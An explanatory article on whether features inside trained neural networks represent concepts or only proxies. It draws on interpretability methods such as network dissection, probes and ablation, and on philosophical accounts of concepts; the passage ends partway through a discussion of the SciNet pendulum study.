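# Testing Whether a Neural Network's Feature Is a Concept or Only a Proxy

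## What is a learned feature, and why can a proxy look like a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers often find a part of a trained network that responds to, say, dogs or true statements. That part may actually be responding to a proxy, which is something that can stand in for another thing in some situations but not all. A good proxy is hard to tell from the real thing on familiar examples, so researchers may be wrong when they conclude, as they commonly do, that the network has learned the concept.

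In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that labels photographs by scene. Its training set held 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene classes, five of them related to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. No label marked an aeroplane, and some of the aviation pictures contain none. Yet one unit, number 150, responded much more strongly to aeroplanes than to other objects. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection with 1,000 object classes, including airliners and warplanes. They classified a picture as an aeroplane whenever the unit's strongest response to it passed a fixed threshold. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Philosophers have since argued over this case, which raises the question of whether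 the network has the concept of an aeroplane.

### Networks, activations and training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In an image network, the first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer takes in the previous layer's activations, and the last layer gives a score for every possible answer. The scene network is convolutional, which means each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each unit's output is therefore a coarse map, with high numbers where the picture contains whatever the unit responds to.

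Training sets the weights. A program runs a labelled photograph through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. After training, the scene network chose the right label out of 365 for 53.3% of new photographs, compared with 0.27% by chance. The procedure includes no instruction to detect aeroplanes. Unit 150 presumably came to respond to them because doing so lowered the error on scene labels, and any other pattern that lowered the error as much would have worked as well.

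### Vehicle and content

A feature is something inside a trained network that responds to a particular property of the input. It may be a single unit or a fixed mixture of units. The last convolutional layer of the scene network, for example, has 512 units, so its activations at any one position are 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. A fixed mixture of these units is a direction in that space.

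The research literature also uses "feature" for a property in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by the philosopher Iwan Williams, collects examples of this confusion. One influential paper describes features as connected by weights, so they must be parts of the network, while another gives the colour red and a dog's snout as features, which are things in the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal thing that carries information, and its content is what the information is about. Unit 150 is a vehicle, or part of one, and its content might be aeroplanes or something that aeroplanes usually have.

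Finding out what a unit computes and finding out what it represents require separate investigations. Bau and colleagues know exactly where unit 150 is and what it computes from the layer below, but that knowledge does not determine what it represents. Williams gives the example of a vision network that responds to dogs and may represent dogs or only "fluffy looking things".

### How researchers find and label features

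Network dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, labels a unit by comparing where it is active in pictures with where each candidate label applies. The researchers treat a unit as active at a position if its activation there is among the top 1% of its activations across all positions and pictures. A separate program, called a segmentation model, marks which pixels belong to which of 1,825 labels for objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They score each pairing of unit and label by intersection over union, which is the area where the unit is active and the label applies, divided by the area where at least one of the two holds. A perfect match scores 100% and no overlap scores 0%. Each unit receives the label with the highest score, and the researchers report matches from 4% upwards, such as unit 150's score of 9.0% for "airplane".

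A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To look for stripes, they run pictures with and without stripes through the network, store one layer's activations, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary becomes the "stripes" direction. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, checks whether moving along that direction changes the network's answer. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, cites a TCAV result in which an image classifier associated aprons with women. A successful probe alone proves little, because a property can be readable from the activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Williams and colleagues adopt a philosophical account in which a representation must drive behaviour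 as well as carry information.

Some units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network fits more features into a layer than the layer has units by giving each feature its own direction. To separate these features, researchers train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation vector x into a longer vector a, most of whose entries are zero, and computes an approximation x̂ of x from a. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of a is a candidate feature without a name. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that researchers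 name an entry by finding what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. These names can be wrong. A September 2026 essay, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, describes how a feature labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and to some unrelated text.

Researchers can test what a feature does by changing the network's internal state and checking whether its output changes. In ablation they remove or zero part of the state, and in steering they add a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Bau and colleagues zeroed the four units most important to the scene label "ski resort", which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units zeroed it fell to 53.5%,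 close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed. In another network, which generates pictures of churches, they set 20 "door" units to high values, an intervention closely related to steering. Doors appeared on the buildings, in sizes and styles that suited them, and almost never in a tree or in the sky. The units evidently help cause the output and are not merely correlated with it.

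### Whether single units store concepts

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, accepts that networks learn concepts of some kind but doubts that they store them in single units. On his account, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when instances of the concept appear and removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction.

Freiesleben's case that networks learn something general rests largely on transfer learning. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data, which would fail if the original training had picked up only quirks of one dataset. TCAV results suggest that some of what networks learn matches human concepts. But noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon. Following earlier researchers, Freiesleben reads this as a sign that networks also use patterns that predict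 well but that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

He uses results from an earlier version of network dissection to argue that concepts are not stored in single units. Even the best examples overlap with their label by no more than 30%, and the threshold for a match is only 4%. Only about a quarter of the candidate concepts match any unit. In one network, up to 37 units match "airplane", and in follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average. He adds that training networks with a penalty that discourages units from specialising in particular classes has sometimes improved performance.

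The low overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem. In the 2020 version of the method, each unit is active over 1% of all image positions by definition, so an object that fills only 0.1% of them cannot score above 10%, however well the unit tracks it. The segmentation model used for comparison is also inaccurate, with a mean overlap of only 23.4% on objects in its own tests. Later ablations had much larger effects than 8%. Across all 365 scene classes, zeroing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. But the researchers chose those units for their importance to a scene, not for their match to one concept. Freiesleben's narrower conclusion, that unit 150 is at most one part of whatever in the network carries information about aeroplanes, therefore still holds.

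### What examples leave open

Even a larger or better-chosen vehicle would need a label, and Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that current methods cannot reliably supply one. He uses the philosophical distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning. People who label pictures of cats rely on the meaning, which includes that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. The network receives only the labelled pictures, which are a small part of the extension. On his account, a network needs only certain abilities, not consciousness, to have a concept. To possess the concept's meaning, it must represent some of the inferences the concept supports. He thinks there is evidence that networks learn such relations, since one internal feature often contributes to several scene labels.

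Researchers use examples to establish which concept a feature stands for, but a set of examples fits more than one meaning. Network dissection has an earlier problem, because its list of labels is limited. The method picks the best match among 1,825 candidates, which may still be wrong if the right label is not on the list. Räz takes this point from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, who argued that we can't infer that a scientific theory is true from its being the best one available. Philosophers call this the "bad lot" argument.

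Researchers could drop the list and look at the active regions themselves, but then they face what W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference. Suppose a region contains an aeroplane. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, notes that the region also contains "a tube with wings". In the published version, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Looking at the region cannot show which description matches what the network responds to, because all of them are true of the region.

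TCAV does somewhat better because researchers choose the examples and can vary them, though in practice their supply is limited. Freiesleben imagines a set of pictures for "basketball" in which the basketballs happen to be the only orange things. The direction the probe finds may then represent the color orange rather than basketballs.

A newer tool drops the fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The candidates can now be anything English can express, which largely meets the bad-lot objection. Underdetermination remains, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, although in tests the descriptions became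 more informative as training went on.

Räz proposes combining methods, much as biologists who model populations trust a result more when several models, each wrong in its own way, agree on it. Researchers could pair TCAV with feature visualisation, which generates an artificial picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. TCAV does not use the optimisation procedure that can lead feature visualisation astray, so a mistake in one method need not recur in the other. Räz also proposes artificial datasets with labels for intermediate properties, such as body parts and textures, so that researchers can check their methods against a known answer. They would first need a principled way to choose those labels.

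He grants that the combination is only as good as the methods in it and never confirms a concept absolutely. But the limit is stricter than that, because by his own account all these methods specify or recognise concepts through a partial set of instances, so their errors are not independent in that respect. Two methods can both show that unit 150 responds to the shape in the middle of the runway without settling whether it responds to an aeroplane or to a winged tube.

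Zhang and colleagues formalise the difficulty by treating a concept as a set of inputs. A group of units separates the concept if, within the available data, the whole group activates for every member of the set and for nothing else. The units can meet this definition even if they also respond to large regions outside the data. Let X be the photographs on which researchers test unit 150, C the set of pictures of aeroplanes, and P the set of pictures of winged tubes. If the same photographs in X belong to both C and P, and the aeroplanes and winged tubes occupy the same regions in them, any overlap or accuracy computed on X is identical for both, and training a probe on either set of labels gives the same probe. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a common practical criterion, that a neuron represents a concept if its activation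 successfully classifies that concept. On X, unit 150 would meet this criterion equally well for C and P.

Ablation cannot show whether the unit detects aeroplanes or only winged tubes. If the network recognises hangars partly by winged tubes, zeroing the unit harms its performance as much as if it recognised them by aeroplanes. The feature would work as an aeroplane detector on every scene in the training set, which is roughly what the philosopher Florian Boge means by a "functional concept proxy". New photographs help only if C and P differ on them. The ImageNet test was not designed to find such photographs, and airliners and most warplanes are winged tubes too. A photograph of a flying wing would be more useful because it shows an aeroplane without the tube.

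## What must a representation do to count as a concept?

A photograph of a flying wing could help show whether unit 150 responds to aeroplanes or to winged tubes. But even if the unit responded correctly to every photograph, many philosophers would deny that the network had the concept of an aeroplane, because they think a concept takes more than correct sorting. In 1976 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and colleagues reported that pigeons could reliably tell photographs with trees from photographs without them. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot*, a paper on animal cognition, quotes a reply from Colin Allen and Marc Hauser. They wrote that a person can learn to pick out distributors from other engine parts by their shape, but that we still wouldn't want to say the person has the concept of a distributor.

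It is hard to say what more a concept requires without deciding in advance whether neural networks have any. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, points out that a demanding enough definition would exclude them by fiat, so he builds on criteria modest enough for some animals to meet. On his account, a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation, with at least minimal meaning, that helps explain successes such as recognising things and drawing inferences.

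### Recombination and independence from the stimulus

Philosophers since Descartes have tended to tie concepts to language, while psychologists often grant them to any animal that responds to different stimuli in suitable ways. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, finds common ground in systematicity, the ability to combine the same representations in different ways. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog, M, sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog, N, as a threat. This is plausibly because the first dog has separate representations of M, N, hunting partners and threats, and can combine M with either role.

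The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a stricter version of this idea, the generality constraint, which Quilty-Dunn (2020) quotes in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. By this standard, the dog should be able to represent N as a hunting partner, even if N never gives it a reason to.

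Camp thinks recombination alone is not enough, since a creature might recombine its representations only in reaction to whatever is in front of it. She also requires stimulus-independence, the ability to use a representation when the thing it represents is absent. Many animals have this ability. They can represent what a distant place is like and travel there by a route they have never taken.

This requirement is hard to apply to a neural network. The scene network computes only in response to a picture, so if the picture counts as the stimulus, the network fails the requirement before any testing. A language model can answer a question about dogs without being shown a dog, but the question is itself a stimulus. Quilty-Dunn, who rejects the requirement, grants for the sake of argument that some coherent notion of stimulus-independence exists, but expects it to be hard to define precisely.

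### Alex the parrot and the minimal semantic net

Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, use a weaker and more testable form of independence. Their model case is Alex, a grey parrot that the scientist Irene Pepperberg worked with for thirty years. In a typical lesson, Alex watched one person hold up an object and ask another person about it. The second person received the object for a right answer and a scolding for a wrong one. The people sometimes swapped roles and brought Alex into the exchange. He learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes.

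Pepperberg then showed him an object, such as something green and round, and asked "What color?" or "What shape?" She also asked what was the same or different about two objects, and included objects and colours that were new to the test. Battaglino (2013), in *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje*, puts his accuracy at about 80%.

The right answer changes with the question while the object stays the same, so the sight of something green can't by itself produce the word "green". *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how*, which restates the theory, draws two conditions from this. The animal needs some mechanism, beyond its sensitivity to green, that uses further information to determine which property it attends to. It must also represent green as a colour, meaning as one value on a dimension.

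The second condition leads to what Newen and Bartels call a minimal semantic net. To have the concept "red", a system needs a concept of at least one contrasting colour, such as green. It also needs concepts of at least two contrasting properties on another dimension, such as round and square. The system must be able to represent a thing as having either colour with either shape, but not as both red and green or both round and square. The smallest net therefore has four concepts on two dimensions.

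This criterion concerns relations among several representations, so unit 150 could not count as a concept on its own, however accurate it was. Newen and Bartels also require some abstraction. Grouping stimuli by a shared cue, as an animal does when it identifies birds by their beaks, is not enough. They count their criteria as met when attributing these abilities is the most fruitful way to explain the behaviour, so researchers can apply the criteria without knowing how the system works. But the most fruitful explanation anyone has considered may still be wrong, which is the "bad lot" problem again.

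### What follows from "red"

A more demanding tradition, inferentialism, goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, and its best-known living defender is Robert Brandom. Brandom holds that grasping a concept is having a practical mastery of the inferences it is involved in. Suppose a parrot has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom compares it to a thermostat, which also responds reliably to one kind of thing. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's colored", so on his view its words have no conceptual content.

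Brandom locates concepts in the public practice of giving and asking for reasons, and doesn't regard them as mental representations. Researchers who study representations can still borrow his requirement by asking whether one representation leads a network to accept or reject others.

*What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* argues that Alex met Brandom's standard, but not by answering the colour and shape questions. Answering "green" to one question and "round" to another shows that he could apply two labels to one object, but not that he knew green things are not red. The evidence that satisfies Newen and Bartels would therefore not convince an inferentialist.

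The paper relies instead on Alex's use of numbers. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that the question "How many?" has no answer until someone says how many of what, since the same deck can count as one pack or as many cards. To answer it, Alex had to connect a number with a kind of thing. He gave the number of items in sets of up to six with 78.9% accuracy, even when the items were unfamiliar and in no particular pattern. He could also give the number of items of one colour and material in a mixture of, for example, red and blue pieces of wood and wool.

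For Brandom, a concept has consequences as well as conditions of use, so giving the right number meets only half of his requirement. Some children can answer "How many marbles?" but fail when asked to give a particular number of marbles. Pepperberg tested whether Alex could go from a number to the matching set. She showed him a tray of intermingled sets of different sizes and asked, for example, what colour the set of six was. He answered correctly 87.9% of the time, with no mistakes in the first ten trials, although he had no direct training on the task. When asked "What color is five?" about a tray with no set of five, he began to answer "none" without prompting.

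Alex could not have managed this by associating each object with a word, because he had to use the number to search the tray. It is less clear whether such a search is an inference. The "none" answers are better evidence, since they suggest that he recognised when no colour would be correct. An inferentialist could still object that he mastered too few inferences. But Brandom says that having a concept is not all or nothing, and nobody draws every inference a concept allows, so no particular number of inferences separates having the concept from lacking it.

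### New kinds of problem and new links

Alex had to use old labels in a new task, and the philosopher Andy Clark made a related ability the mark of a concept. According to Boge, Clark argued in 1993 that a system with concepts must be capable of "structure-transforming generalisations", which means reworking its way of solving one kind of problem so that it can solve another. It isn't enough that people can interpret the system's internal states in terms of concepts. Recognising a dog in a new photograph wouldn't qualify, because it only applies an old solution to a new case.

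Boge illustrates the difference with a network that responds to dogs but has not learned how being a dog depends on legs, fur and ears. It may label ordinary photographs well but could fail at a new kind of task, such as picking out dogs with an injured leg, because the solution depends on those connections.

Defenders of networks reply that layers nearer the input often do respond to simple parts such as ears. Boge accepts that this reply may work for things with visible parts but doubts that it works when the connections are more abstract. He thinks the important links are between a concept and others that are just as complex. He borrows an example from Gadi Singer of Intel Labs. Students starting a course in epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics". Their concept grows richer as they connect the subject with prions, the effects of diabetes on certain cells, and much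 else.

Boge calls this ability semantic plasticity, because the new links must lead to representations that already have meaning. If thinking of epigenetics began to trigger random flashes in a student's mind's eye, the student's concept of epigenetics would be no richer.

He doubts that networks have enough of this plasticity. His main reason is that ordinary training minimises one loss function and so pursues one objective, whereas a person can practise arithmetic and then turn to music. A network's fixed architecture also limits how many links a feature can have, but he concedes that a brain's finite number of neurons does the same.

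This argument is weaker than it looks, because a network with a single objective may still have to learn about several subjects. A language model that learns to predict the next word of a biology textbook and of a book on harmony, for example, has to learn about both. Transfer learning also gives a trained network a new objective. Boge himself expected that it might soon become much easier to defend attributing concepts to networks with several kinds of input. Researchers cannot tell from the form of the loss function whether a network gains meaningful links, so they have to look for the links directly.

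### Fodor's objection

On the views described so far, having a concept means being able to do something. Jerry Fodor, probably the most influential opponent of this idea, held that an internal state is the concept "dog" because a law of nature connects it with dogs, not because of its links to other concepts. This view is called atomism, since each concept could in principle have its content without the others. On this view, someone could have the concept "dog" and never infer that dogs have legs, so the absence of such an inference would not show that the concept was missing.

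Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, quote the five conditions that Fodor set for any theory of concepts in 1998, and turn several of them into tests of image networks. In outline, the conditions are:

1. Concepts are mental particulars that function as causes and effects.
2. Concepts apply to things in the world, which fall under them.
3. Concepts are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a complex representation inherits its content from its constituents.
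4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public, so two people who share a concept have tokens of literally the same type.

None of these requires a thinker to be able to draw any particular inference. The third resembles Camp's systematicity, but it concerns what thoughts are made of rather than what a creature can do with them.

In a 2004 article, Fodor attacked the idea, which he called pragmatism, that having a concept means knowing something, usually how to do something. Quilty-Dunn explains why Fodor thought this idea was circular. Fodor and his allies use processes that operate on mental representations to explain abilities such as inference, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the default in cognitive science. If the ability to infer were also what made something a representation of dogs, the ability and the representation would depend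 on each other.

Quilty-Dunn adds a thought experiment about someone who has stored the concept "horse that is smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth" but has too little working memory to complete any longer thought that uses it. If a brain chip supplied more memory, the person could use the concept at once. They seem to have had the concept all along, so Quilty-Dunn concludes that having a concept may be no more than storing the right symbol.

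Atomism faces what Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, describe as the doorknob problem. People typically get the concept "doorknob" from experiences of doorknobs and not of, say, dill pickles. If the concept doesn't consist in anything people believe about doorknobs, it is unclear why they should acquire it by learning about doorknobs. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend the opposite view. They argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning arises from the relations between internal states. If they are right, a network that lacks enough of the relations for "dog" lacks some of the concept's meaning.

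Researchers can test for concepts without settling this dispute. Quilty-Dunn accepts that abilities can be excellent evidence of a concept even though they aren't part of having it, just as a fever can be good evidence of an infection without being part of the infection. For Fodor's side, then, a network's failure to infer "has legs" from "dog" is a reason to doubt that it has the concept, but the cause could also be a limit elsewhere in the system, like the lack of working memory in the thought experiment. Researchers can check this more easily in a network than in a person, for example by giving the network more room for intermediate steps and seeing whether it then makes the inference.

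Fodor's theory also gives researchers a reason to test what a feature responds to. If content depends on what a state is lawfully connected with, researchers have to find out whether unit 150 is connected with aeroplanes or with winged tubes. A photograph of a flying wing would help answer this even if the network can't infer anything about aeroplanes. One wrong answer would not settle the question, since people who have the concept of an aeroplane also misidentify aeroplanes.

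### Whether concepts require consciousness

Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that mental states are about things only because of some connection with consciousness. If they are right, an unconscious network has no mental representations and so no concepts. Boge gives an example in which conscious experience seems to perform part of a concept's function. Someone imagines a triangle, varies the lengths of its sides and concludes directly from the image that its angles have a constant sum, without being able to put the whole argument into words.

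Other philosophers accept tacit representations, which guide behaviour without having to enter consciousness or speech. Boge does not decide between the two sides. He sees little evidence that present networks are conscious, though he doesn't rule out that networks could be, and he argues from missing or wrong links because that argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Both sides can therefore use the tests, but someone who thinks concepts require consciousness can only count a failed test against a network, not accept a passed test as proof of a concept.

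### Shea and Fisher on language models

Machery (2026), reviewing the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface*, describes a revival of philosophical interest in concepts after a 15-year lull. In an earlier article, *Concepts as plug play devices*, Shea (2022) stressed that people use concepts to work things out when no current stimulus prompts them, and that each concept gives access to a large body of information. The concept of Paris, for example, lets Shea retrieve the belief that Paris is the capital of France. Concepts often also give access to information by plugging into specialised systems, such as those for perception and movement, which people use to simulate situations.

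*Distinctively Human*, Fisher's commentary on the book, uses lavender as an example. A person who knows that lavender is a purple plant can infer that some plants are purple. The concept also draws on stored concrete experience. Fisher notes that language models seem to lack many of the specialised systems involved, which raises the question of whether they can have concepts.

Shea's reply in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* treats "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define in several ways. A narrow definition might require only that a system can combine representations freely for any purpose. Young children, computer systems and perhaps some animals could then have concepts without the powerful reasoning that Shea describes in people. A rich definition might also require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Real systems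 may have these attributes to varying degrees.

He thinks language models differ deeply from people, because current chatbots do not combine general reasoning with specialised simulation as people do. But he allows that if a language model learns which colours resemble which, it may already have a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run simulations.

Shea advises saying which attributes one means by "concept" and what those attributes explain. Researchers who test networks should therefore state which criterion they are applying, because a network could meet some criteria and fail others.

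| Criterion | Test it suggests for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Systematic recombination | Present familiar things and properties in combinations that the training data left out. |
| Stimulus-independence | Set a task that requires the representation when the thing itself is absent from the input. |
| Minimal semantic net | Ask about the colour and then the shape of the same object, and check that colours combine with shapes but exclude one another. |
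| Adaptation to a new kind of case | Change the problem so that the old solution no longer works unless the network modifies it. |
| Semantic plasticity | Teach the network something new about a thing, and check whether it uses the new link in other tasks. |
| Mastery of inferences | Check what the network accepts or rejects once it has applied a label, as well as when it applies the label. |
| Connection with the right things in the world (Fodor) | Use inputs on which the concept and its likely proxy differ, and see which of them the feature follows. |
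| Functioning as a cause (Fodor) | Change or remove the representation, and see whether the output changes as it should. |

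## What is a functional concept proxy, and how can a changed task expose one?

A feature can do everything a concept would do on the tasks researchers have tried and still lack the links a concept needs. Boge calls such a feature a functional concept proxy. He starts from the ordinary meaning of "proxy". A company director may appoint a proxy to vote at one meeting, but the proxy doesn't take over the director's other duties. Statisticians use a proxy variable to measure something they cannot observe, because the two correlate strongly, though usually not perfectly. In both cases one thing replaces another only within limits, so a definition of a proxy has to state those limits.

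For concepts, the limits are a set of tasks, such as classifying things, forming new categories or making predictions. Within that set, the proxy must play the concept's causal roles. When a person recognises a dog, for example, the concept may cause them to say "look, a dog" and to infer that shouting "sit" might influence it. On Boge's definition, something x in a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks T if x plays all the causal roles of a concept in every task in T, but not in some task outside T. If R(y, t) stands for the causal roles that the concept y plays in task t, and R(x, t) for those that x plays, the definition has two parts:

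- R(y, t) ⊆ R(x, t) for every task t in T
- R(y, t′) ⊈ R(x, t′) for at least one task t′ outside T

Suppose a network has a feature, d, that responds to fur around a snout.

| Task | With the concept "dog" | With the feature d |
|---|---|---|
| t₁: Say whether an ordinary photograph shows a dog | Right answer | Right answer |
| t₂: Separate ordinary photographs of dogs from photographs of cars | Right answer | Right answer |
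| t₃: Say whether a shaved dog is a dog | Yes | No, because there is no fur |
| t₄: Say how many legs a dog probably has when a sofa hides its body | Four | No answer, because d has no link to anything about legs |

The feature is a functional concept proxy for "dog" relative to {t₁, t₂}, but not relative to {t₁, t₂, t₃}, because it fails on t₃, which is in that set.

Read strictly, the definition requires a feature to perform without error inside T. Unit 150, for example, made mistakes even on the task that made it look like an aeroplane detector. Researchers can call it a proxy for "aeroplane" only if they accept approximate performance, and the definition doesn't set a limit on error.

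### Regression terms, doors and robot arms

The definition is very permissive in another respect. A reviewer asked Boge whether several simpler systems would also have functional concept proxies, and he mostly agreed that they might. If a linear regression model, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of terms, includes a term for socio-economic status, he thinks the model presumably has a proxy for it, but only because its designers put it there. He gives the same answer for an automatic door whose electric eye detects people. If engineers trained the door by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that work, it might develop proxies for things nobody designed it to recognise.

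He also considers a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes. While learning to separate dogs from other things, it might develop proxies for ears and tails. But he would want evidence of this, and he knows of such evidence only for deep neural networks.

SHRDLU, an early program by Terry Winograd, is a harder case. It simulated a robot arm that moved blocks, and it answered typed questions about them. It could work out what the word "it" referred to, and could deduce an example to answer whether a block can support a pyramid. Boge grants that SHRDLU may have had proxies for "block" and "pyramid", but doubts that it developed them from scratch. He makes a similar point about a program by Patrick Winston that learned to describe arches from examples. Its programmers had supplied the relations it needed, such as "left of" and "supported by", so the proxy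 for "arch" was arguably there by design.

He distinguishes deep networks by their ability to develop proxies themselves, although the definition doesn't require this. He thinks it makes no sense to say that the Rydberg formula, a short equation for the spacing of spectral lines with one adjustable constant, could develop a proxy for anything. Networks differ, in his view, because they can learn almost any relation between inputs and outputs and adapt to many purposes. These abilities are a matter of degree, since there is no sharp point at which an equation gains them as more adjustable constants are added. We therefore learn little from calling something a functional concept proxy unless researchers also say how the proxy arose, on which tasks it works and where it stops working.

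### Five steps for exposing a proxy

Boge's argument suggests a test with five steps:

1. Find a feature that is active when the concept applies.
2. Change or remove the feature, and check that the network's performance changes as it would if the concept were changed or lost.
3. List the other representations that the concept should be linked to.
4. Alter the task so that success depends on one of those links, and keep everything else as similar as possible.
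5. Examine the errors to find out whether the link is missing, or whether the feature has links to patterns that mean nothing.

The first two steps correspond to Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept, and a proxy passes both. Boge supports the second step with a comparison to Alzheimer's disease. Patients who can no longer name a thing also tend to fail at sorting it, defining it or matching its name to a picture, which suggests that the disease has damaged the concept and not just one way of using it. The comparison implies a stricter version of the step than researchers usually apply. If a feature functions as the concept "dog", ablating it should harm every task that requires knowledge of dogs, not only the one that led researchers to the feature.

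Some networks may not have a feature that researchers can isolate. Boge would still attribute a proxy to such a network if its performance gave enough reason to, just as people attribute concepts to each other without looking inside the brain. Researchers cannot carry out the intervention in that case, so the network's errors are their only evidence for the conclusion.

He names two signs that a feature is only a proxy, and a network can show both. One is a missing link, where the network cannot make an inference that anyone with the concept could make, as in the task with the sofa. The other is a meaningless link, which connects the feature with a pattern unrelated to the subject, such as the greyish-violet smudges that one image generator added to bedrooms, or the faint noise that makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. This kind of link shows up when an irrelevant change alters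 the network's answer.

A third possible cause of an error on the altered task is that the network represents the legs of dogs but uses the information badly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that an internal state represents something if the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but they still have the map. Before concluding that a link is missing, researchers should check whether the network can do the rest of the task when given the linked information directly.

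### Heavy particles and data planing

Boge applies this reasoning to two earlier physics studies. In one, *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) asked which properties of a particle collision a network uses to classify it. They simulated a million proton collisions that produce an electron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle. The network had to tell whether each pair came from an ordinary photon or from a hypothetical heavy particle called Z′.

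It received only the energy and momentum of the electron and positron. The most useful clue is the pair's invariant mass m, calculated from m² = (p₊ + p₋)², where p₊ and p₋ each combine the energy and momentum of one particle. The masses of pairs from a Z′ cluster around the mass of the Z′ itself, while those of pairs from a photon are spread out smoothly.

Chang and colleagues remove this clue with a method they call data planing. They divide the range of masses into bins and weight each collision by the inverse of the number in its bin. If one bin holds 900 collisions and another holds 100, each collision in the first gets a weight proportional to 1/900 and each in the second a weight proportional to 1/100, so both bins count equally. The masses of both kinds of collision are then evenly spread, so mass no longer helps to tell them apart. They then train a new network on the weighted data.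 If it performs much worse than the original, the removed quantity was useful for the task.

The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen Z′ collision higher than a randomly chosen photon collision. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. In one physical model, the Z′ interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, as a photon does. A deep network reached an AUC of 0.989 in this case. Adding the invariant mass as an input hardly changed the AUC, so the network had apparently already extracted the mass information from the energies and momenta. A new network trained on data planed for mass had an AUC of 0.494.

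In the other model, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, and this also affects the directions in which the electron and positron fly off. Planing for mass lowered the AUC of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, from 0.763 to 0.627, so the data still contained some other useful information. The researchers suspected a difference in rapidity, a quantity that depends on how closely a particle's path follows the beam. The linear network's output had a 0.90 correlation with this difference. After they planed for both mass and rapidity difference, the linear network's AUC fell to 0.524 and a deep network's was 0.532, both close to random guessing.

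Boge takes the results as evidence that the networks had proxies for "mass" and "rapidity". He describes the information as having been removed after training, but Chang and colleagues trained new networks on the planed data. This matters for the second step of the test because planing shows that a network cannot learn the task without information about mass, but not which part of the original network held that information or how removing that part would have affected the network. Boge recognises that nobody had located the relevant units, and only supposes that ablating them would have had the same effect.

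### SciNet and the pendulum

The other study, by Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, did locate units. Their network, SciNet, has two parts. An encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers, and a decoder answers a question using only the question and those numbers. In one experiment the observations were 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum over five seconds, and the question was where the pendulum would be at a chosen time within ten seconds. The position x at time t follows

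x(t) = A₀ e^(−bt/2m) cos(ωt + δ₀), where ω = √(κ/m) · √(1 − b²/4mκ).

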